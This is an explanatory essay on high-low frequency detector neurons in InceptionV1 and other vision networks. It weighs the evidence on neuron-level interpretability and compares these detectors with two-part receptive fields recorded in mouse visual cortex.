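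Cammarata also reinterprets the classic evidence from *Zoom In*, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah, now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published example. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview, reports that Cammarata believes the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape that cars and cats share.

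Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's original function branches into related ones during training. For example, one language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Neuron 376 fits this idea well, since a preference for furry boundaries could easily develop from a response to boundaries in general. The double curve neuron fits less obviously, unless its two curves turn out to share a higher Fourier mode.

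The retrained network is strong evidence that messy deep layers are avoidable, but it is not the network that contains the fifteen detectors. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and reports that even its hardest-to-interpret neurons came to respond to related features. Both results matter most for deep layers, while many neurons in the early layers already had clear descriptions.

Most of the other new evidence comes from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These percentages depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one job. ReLU neurons in InceptionV1 have only a positive pole.

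In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single dominant role, though some were polysemantic.

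In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examine what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one asking who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

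This distinction is also useful for vision. Neuron 376 may fire for both furry and plain boundaries, but if its output contributes to boundary detection in later layers in both cases, the single label "boundary" is enough. The finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers is harder to apply to InceptionV1, because a transformer's layers add their outputs to a shared running total and InceptionV1 has no equivalent.

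Another argument for neurons is that the features of sparse autoencoders may not be any sparser. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons in language models were as sparse a set of features as the ones from sparse autoencoders. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

Other evidence points the other way. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations, using 23 open language models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A circuit can therefore have readable parts and still be too large to follow. The same news summary reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment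 Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. It also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

The evidence most relevant to the boundary circuit comes from AlexNet, where Entezari and Bair found their blur-boundary units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the network's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The components explained AlexNet more completely than the neurons did and were easier for people to interpret. This favours describing the circuit with combinations of neurons, though not necessarily the combinations a sparse autoencoder finds.

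### Which parts do later layers read?

Cammarata's objection to the car circuit suggests a way to decide whether to describe neuron 376 alone or in combination with other neurons. A combination of neurons is a useful part of a circuit if later neurons take that combination as input. In the example with the companion neuron, a later neuron that uses plain boundaries should have a positive weight from neuron 376 and a negative weight from the companion. A later neuron for furry animals might take input mainly from the companion.

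The weights from mixed3b to mixed4a are public, so researchers could look for these patterns after training an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b. They could also remove only the fur-specific direction from the layer's activations and see which mixed4a neurons change. If neurons that respond to fur change and those that respond to smooth shapes do not, the description of the circuit needs two boundary features in place of neuron 376. If nearly every later neuron uses neuron 376 in the same way for both kinds of boundary, the single neuron is the simpler and better part.

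## Do other networks and animal brains have such detectors?

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports neurons similar to InceptionV1's fifteen detectors in three other convolutional networks, which makes it less likely that the detectors are an accident of InceptionV1's architecture or of one training run. Neuroscientists have since found cells with a related preference in the visual cortex of mice.

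Two systems can share a feature without sharing the circuit behind it, because many different sets of weights could produce a neuron that appears to detect that feature. Matching weights are therefore stronger evidence of similarity than matching features. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls it "pretty cool" that networks learn the same features, but finds it more remarkable that they also learn the same weights connecting those features.

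### AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50

Schubert and colleagues found individual neurons in these networks that resemble the fifteen. In each network, these neurons together cover all 360 degrees, although their exact orientations differ a little.

| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Second convolution | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

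Depth here is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Schubert and colleagues point out how similar the depths are, but a short network has few possible depths. AlexNet's layers are about 14 percentage points apart, so the layers on either side of its second layer would be at roughly 14% and 43%.

Window size may explain the agreement better. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide with a stride of 4, its pooling is 3 wide with a stride of 2, and its second-layer filters are 5 wide. A second-layer neuron therefore has a window 11 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide, close to the 43 pixels of a detector in InceptionV1. A detector needs a window large enough to hold two textures and a ReLU between two rounds of filtering, and these layers may be among the first to have both.

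The researchers also factorised the detectors' weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, keeping the two strongest factors in each. Again, one factor's visualisation showed fine texture and the other's showed a smooth pattern, and their spatial arrangements were near mirror images. AlexNet is informative because only one convolutional layer comes before its detectors, so it must build both factors directly from its first filters.

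This is evidence that the networks share a circuit as well as a feature. However, only AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 appear in both comparisons. Schubert and colleagues show only matching neurons for InceptionV4 and only factors for InceptionV3.

They present each neuron beside its "most similar counterpart" in InceptionV1. They give no similarity score, no count of how many neurons in each layer qualify, and no comparison with what chance would produce. Picking the best match from a whole layer makes an accidental resemblance more likely. Suppose that one neuron in a hundred would look like a given detector by accident. A layer of 256 neurons would then contain at least one such neuron with a probability of

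1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%,

and it would contain a match for every one of eight directions about half the time. The true rate is probably far below one in a hundred, because fine texture beside a smooth area is a distinctive picture. Untrained copies of the same networks would show what the rate is. Researchers could show rotated gratings to trained and untrained copies and count how many neurons in each prefer one polarity of contrast.

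Entezari and Bair counted 36 blur-boundary units in AlexNet. They found these units by searching photographs, not by looking for counterparts to InceptionV1's neurons, so the way Schubert and colleagues chose their matches can't explain the result.

Schubert and colleagues also examined a copy of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. They found three candidate detectors, which they describe as approximate, for contrasts running upwards, downwards and from left to right. They expect such detectors to form in networks trained on most practical datasets, but accept that someone could construct an artificial dataset on which none would form.

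### Vision transformers and newer convolutional networks

Apparently no one has published a search for individual neurons of this kind in a vision transformer, or in a convolutional network newer than these. Recent research on frequency mostly concerns whole layers. *Beyond Compression* (2026), for example, examines at which layers frequency information becomes easier or harder to read out. It cites an earlier argument that self-attention, through which image patches exchange information, weakens high frequencies more and more with depth. If that is right, the early layers of a transformer are the best place to look for frequency-contrast detectors.

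*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports hand labels for about 6,600 sparse-autoencoder features, 200 from each layer of three transformers. The labelled features include edges, curves and low-frequency textures like those in convolutional networks, but none of the paper's eleven categories is for frequency contrast. This is only weak evidence that transformers lack such features, since the labellers could have filed them under "texture" or "miscellaneous". The researchers tested curve features with artificial curves at every angle, and the same kind of test with pairs of gratings could check for frequency-contrast features.

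Early frequency-contrast features might be less useful in a transformer because it starts by cutting the image into patches, which are 14 or 16 pixels wide in these three networks. One early feature detects L-shaped corners but fails when a corner is split between patches. A frequency-contrast detector would have the same problem. If the edge of the hummingbird's head fell between two patches, one would contain only feathers and the other only blurred garden, and the network could not compare them until an attention step.

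The closest evidence comes from DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on its activations. They then measured how much each direction contributed to linear models that predict depth, object regions or image class from those activations. Three families of directions contributed most to the depth predictions. One family responds to local frequency transitions, and the paper cites *High-Low Frequency Detectors* in describing it.

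These are directions in a layer's activations, so they don't show that DINOv2 has single neurons for frequency contrast. They suggest that a network can represent frequency contrast without learning to name objects. The link with depth makes sense because blur indicates distance from the plane of focus, and Schubert and colleagues mention that virtual-reality displays use blur as a depth cue. The linear model for object regions relied mainly on boundary features instead. As with other probes, these results don't show that DINOv2 itself uses the information.

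### Recording from the mouse visual cortex

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues asked how much an image can change while a brain cell keeps responding strongly to it. They recorded from the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each experiment had four steps.

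1. An awake mouse with its head held still watched 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. A microscope recorded thousands of neurons, which carried a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell is active.
2. Overnight, the researchers trained a convolutional network to predict every neuron's response to a photograph.
3. They used the network to synthesise images that ought to excite chosen neurons.
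4. The next day, they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons again.

The predictive network has three convolutional layers that all the neurons share, and a separate set of weights for each neuron. It also corrects for eye movements and for how alert and active the mouse is. The researchers tested it on 100 photographs that they had kept out of training and shown ten times each. A neuron's response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next, which limits how well any model can predict it. They therefore calculated

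CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max,

where CC_abs is the correlation between the predicted and the average recorded responses, and CC_max is the highest correlation that the neuron's own variability allows. For example, a correlation of 0.5 with a ceiling of 0.7 gives a score of about 0.71. That was also the median for 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. Squaring it gives 0.5, so for a typical neuron the network captures about half of the variation that a perfect model could.

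To synthesise images, the researchers first used feature visualization to find the single most exciting image for a neuron. They then searched for twenty images at once, minimising

(1/20) Σ_i max(0.85 − r_i / r_best, 0) − λ min d(I_i, I_j),

where r_i is the predicted response to image I_i, r_best is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and d is the distance between two images, pixel by pixel. The first term disappears once every image reaches 85% of the best response. The second pushes apart whichever two images are most alike. The method adapts the one that Cadena and colleagues had used to find images that excite units in VGG-19.

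Pixel distance, which the mouse study used, rewards shifting a texture because moving fine stripes by half a cycle swaps light and dark. The diversity term in the search for mixed3a 136 does not reward such shifts. The mouse study could therefore show whether a neuron tolerates shifts, which the published batch for mixed3a 136 does not test.

### A receptive field in two parts

For some neurons, the twenty images were almost identical. A few neurons behaved like classical complex cells, responding to stripes in different positions. Many had what Ding and colleagues call a bipartite receptive field. One part contained the same pattern in all twenty images, while the other seemed to show a different piece of the same texture each time.

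To test this description, the researchers built new images from it:

image = m_V T + m_F B.

Here T is a random crop from a texture synthesised for that neuron, B is the neuron's most exciting image, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts of the receptive field. For comparison, they also made images in which the texture filled the whole receptive field. All responses below come from live recordings.

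| Images shown to the mouse | Average response |
|---|---|
| The twenty varied images | 75% of the response to the most exciting image |
| Two-part images | 86% of the response to the varied images |
| Texture over the whole field | 31% of the response to the varied images |
| Most exciting image, fixed part masked | 74% of the response to the full image |
| Most exciting image, variable part masked | 33% of the response to the full image |
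| Two-part images, fixed part replaced with pieces of photographs | 55% of the response to the two-part images |
| Two-part images, texture replaced with another neuron's | 74% of the response to the two-part images |

The difference between 86% and 31% is the best evidence for the two-part description, because a neuron driven only by its preferred texture should have responded well when that texture filled the field. The 86% is relative to the varied images, which evoked weaker responses than the most exciting image, so the two-part images probably reached about two-thirds of a neuron's best response.

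Masking the texture reduced the response by two-thirds, so the texture contributes more than the fixed pattern. However, another neuron's texture worked fairly well in its place, which suggests that a typical neuron needs some texture there, but not a very specific one. Masking also left a little of the hidden part visible, so these figures may understate how much both parts matter.

Similarity to the most exciting image does not fully explain why the varied images excited the neurons. When the researchers changed the most exciting image in random directions, the results evoked only 55% of the response to the varied images, even though they were closer to the most exciting image in pixel distance. Photographs chosen for the same closeness evoked 63%. The varied images also differed enough for the mouse's visual system to distinguish them, despite its poor eyesight. From the activity of the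 recorded V1 neurons, a simple classifier could tell which of two varied images the mouse was watching, with a median accuracy of 80%.

The microscope could also have blended the signals of two neighbouring cells, one preferring a texture and the other a fixed pattern, making them look like a single two-part cell. Ding and colleagues therefore recorded from six more mice with electrodes. They found similar two-part fields, and cells with more signs of contamination did not score higher.

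The cells don't form a sharply separate class. The researchers calculated an index of how well each neuron's predicted response held up as the variable part covered more of the field. The median was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for real neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. In nine of the 14 mice, the researchers also deliberately tested neurons that tolerated a lot of variation. In the other five, they chose at random from the neurons that responded reliably and that the network predicted well (about 79% of those recorded), and the findings still held.

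### Fine patterns beside coarse ones

The spatial frequency results come from the predictive network. For each of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the researchers compared the network's preferred patterns in the two parts of the field. About 77% of the neurons preferred a higher frequency in the variable part, and about 5% in the fixed part.

The search itself could favour this result, because a small shift changes more pixels in a fine texture than in a coarse one. Simulated complex cells put through the same procedure did show the same bias, but Ding and colleagues describe it as very marginal.

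They then tested how the predicted responses changed when they put different pieces of photographs into one part of the field. The predicted response tended to rise with the frequency in the variable part for 65% of neurons, and to fall with the frequency in the fixed part for 79%. The correlations were weak, with medians of 0.09 and −0.14, so frequency alone accounted for about 1% to 2% of the variation in a typical neuron's predicted response.

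The researchers tested whether the division between a neuron's two parts matches object boundaries. They searched more than a million crops from photographs of birds that people had outlined. The crops predicted to excite a neuron most were more likely than random crops to contain a boundary, and the boundary tended to follow the division between the neuron's two parts. For 51% of neurons, the match was significantly better than in random crops with a boundary, and for 5% it was worse.

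Finally, they replaced each bird and its background with gratings. This removed everything about the bird except its outline and produced four kinds of image in equal numbers. The researchers recorded which image the network predicted would excite each neuron most.

| Most exciting image | Share of neurons | Share if neurons had no preference |
|---|---|---|
| One grating, no boundary | 0.9% | 25% |
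| Boundary, different orientations | 21.6% | 25% |
| Boundary, different frequencies | 39.2% | 25% |
| Boundary, both different | 38.3% | 25% |

Of the real neurons, 99.1% preferred an image with a boundary, compared with the 75% expected by chance, since three-quarters of the images had one. In contrast, 83% of simulated simple cells and 75% of simulated complex cells preferred a single grating with no boundary. Among the real neurons, 77.5% preferred an image with a difference in frequency and 59.9% preferred one with a difference in orientation, so frequency matters more but is not the only cue.

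The test selects only the image with the strongest response from about eight million, so it doesn't show how much weaker the response to a single grating would be. A list of top photographs has the same limitation. The low frequencies had cycles of about 8 to 30 pixels in a window 36 pixels wide, so some of the preferred images may contain a brightness edge, as may the gratings used for InceptionV1.

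*How mice see* (2026), a University of Göttingen press release about the study, quotes Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, as saying that the predicted images are "not fantasies of our AI model". This is right for the synthesised images, because the researchers tested them in live mice. They did not show the mice the grating images. The network learned from photographs, so its predictions for such artificial patterns are less certain.

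### How similar are the mouse cells to the artificial detectors?

Ding and colleagues write that the cells they describe closely parallel high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that both help to detect boundaries. Both respond best to finer content on one side of the receptive field and coarser content on the other. Both also have an analogue of polarity, since swapping the two sides would put the coarse pattern on the side where the cell responds best to texture.

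The InceptionV1 detectors and the mouse cells differ most on the low-frequency side. In InceptionV1, a detector's LF-factor responds to low frequencies in general. A mouse cell responds to a particular coarse pattern in a particular position, which the press release compares to the arrangement of a mouth and nose on a face. The blurred garden behind a hummingbird might suit almost any high-low frequency detector with the right orientation, but it might suit a mouse cell only where the garden's patches of light and shade matched the cell's pattern.

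The swap test gives some evidence for this difference, because putting pieces of photographs in the fixed part reduced the response to 55%. It isn't conclusive, because some of those pieces must have contained fine texture, which would also lower the response of a high-low frequency detector. A fairer test would replace the fixed pattern with other smooth patterns of the same frequency.

The preference is also far more common in mouse V1 than in mixed3a. About 77% of the V1 neurons tested prefer finer content in the variable part, and this looks like a general tendency that varies in strength from cell to cell. In mixed3a, the fifteen detectors that specialise in this preference make up only 6% of the layer.

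The spatial scales in the mouse and the network are hard to compare. The "high" frequencies in the grating test had one cycle every 6 to 16 degrees of the mouse's view. A person would see these as broad stripes, since 6 degrees is a little more than the width of three fingers at arm's length. The difference in scale doesn't undermine the comparison, because high and low frequencies only need to differ within one receptive field, but a mouse would have to be very close to a bird to use the fine feathers that excite mixed3a 136.

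Nobody knows yet whether the circuits are alike. Ding and colleagues examined wiring in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse's visual cortex with a map of its synapses, the connections between cells. They studied 19 sending neurons and 706 connected pairs. The receiving neuron usually tolerated more variation than the sending one. On a scale where simulated simple cells score 0 and simulated complex cells score 1, the average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for pairs whose fibres passed close together without connecting.

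This small difference fits the old idea that cells build tolerance by combining less tolerant inputs. It doesn't show whether a two-part cell receives separate groups of high-frequency and low-frequency inputs, as the detectors in AlexNet and InceptionV1 do. Ding and colleagues hope a more complete map will show how a cell's inputs together produce its two parts.

The claim that mice use these cells to separate objects from backgrounds is an inference from what excites the cells. Ding and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which mice separated figures from backgrounds by texture, and an earlier finding that people often see the region of higher frequency as the object. Silencing the two-part cells during such a task would test the claim directly. The cells themselves don't seem to distinguish objects from backgrounds, because in grating images where the background had the finer grating,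 the variable part lined up with the background.

Researchers could make the comparison more exact by using the same method to synthesise twenty varied images for each of the fifteen detectors, then calculating the same index of how well the response is maintained. If the detectors accept any smooth pattern on their low-frequency side, both sides should vary across the twenty images. Ding and colleagues found that a description with two variable parts fitted the mouse cells worse than one with a variable part and a fixed part.

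### Why might both have them?

The researchers' methods may have created the likeness. They used a convolutional network to study the mouse cells, and showed the mice photographs from ImageNet, the dataset used to train InceptionV1. A convolutional network might tend to make any cell appear to compare textures, even one that doesn't.

Several results count against this. The network learned to predict the responses of mouse neurons, not to classify objects. Its images had the predicted effect in living animals, and a different network architecture produced similar images. When simulated simple and complex cells went through the same training and image search, they did not develop the preference for boundaries.

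The researchers also repeated the work with a model trained on mouse responses to films. They used its predicted responses to the ImageNet photographs to train a second network, which generated new images. In three more mice, the varied images made this way evoked 80% of the response to the most exciting image. The two-part fields therefore don't depend on recording responses to photographs. The frequency results are less certain because they rest on the predictive network alone.

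Another possible explanation is that mice and networks develop filters for similar frequencies because they adapt to similar images. In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) used theory and experiments to show that a convolutional network's sensitivity to different frequencies follows from how common those frequencies are in natural images, where low and middle frequencies dominate.

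The overall mix of frequencies in an image can't fully explain a detector that compares two places, because it doesn't specify where each frequency occurs. Randomly shifting every wave that makes up the hummingbird photograph would preserve the mix but spread the texture evenly over the picture, so the sharp bird in front of a smooth garden would disappear. These detectors depend on natural images having regions that each have a fairly uniform texture. A network trained on images scrambled this way should still develop filters for high and low frequencies, but would have little use for detectors that compare them.

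Camera blur is one source of such regions, and Schubert and colleagues mention bokeh, the look of an out-of-focus background in a photograph. Blur may largely explain the detectors in InceptionV1, since ImageNet contains many pictures of a sharp object against a blurred background. It is a poor explanation for the mouse cells, because laboratory mice don't grow up looking at photographs, although their own eyes may blur some of what they see. The predictive network also used images shrunk to 64 by 36 pixels, a size at which mild blur is invisible.

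Scenes without blur also contain frequency contrasts, such as a smooth sky above rough grass. This could explain the upward and downward candidates in the network trained on Places, where deep focus is probably more common. To measure how much blur contributes, one could train one network on photographs in focus throughout and another on the same photographs with artificially blurred backgrounds. If blur is the main cause, the first network should develop far fewer detectors.

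Part of the likeness may also have a simpler cause than adaptation to images. A neuron that adds some rectified filter responses and subtracts others will usually favour different patterns in different parts of its window. If the inputs include both fine and coarse filters, some of these neurons will prefer a frequency contrast even when their weights are random. This would not explain why trained networks have whole families that cover every direction, or why most of the mouse neurons put the finer pattern in the variable part. The simulated simple and complex cells can't rule out this explanation, because they have no second round of filtering. Running the mouse study's image search on an untrained network with two rounds would show how often such two-part fields appear by chance.
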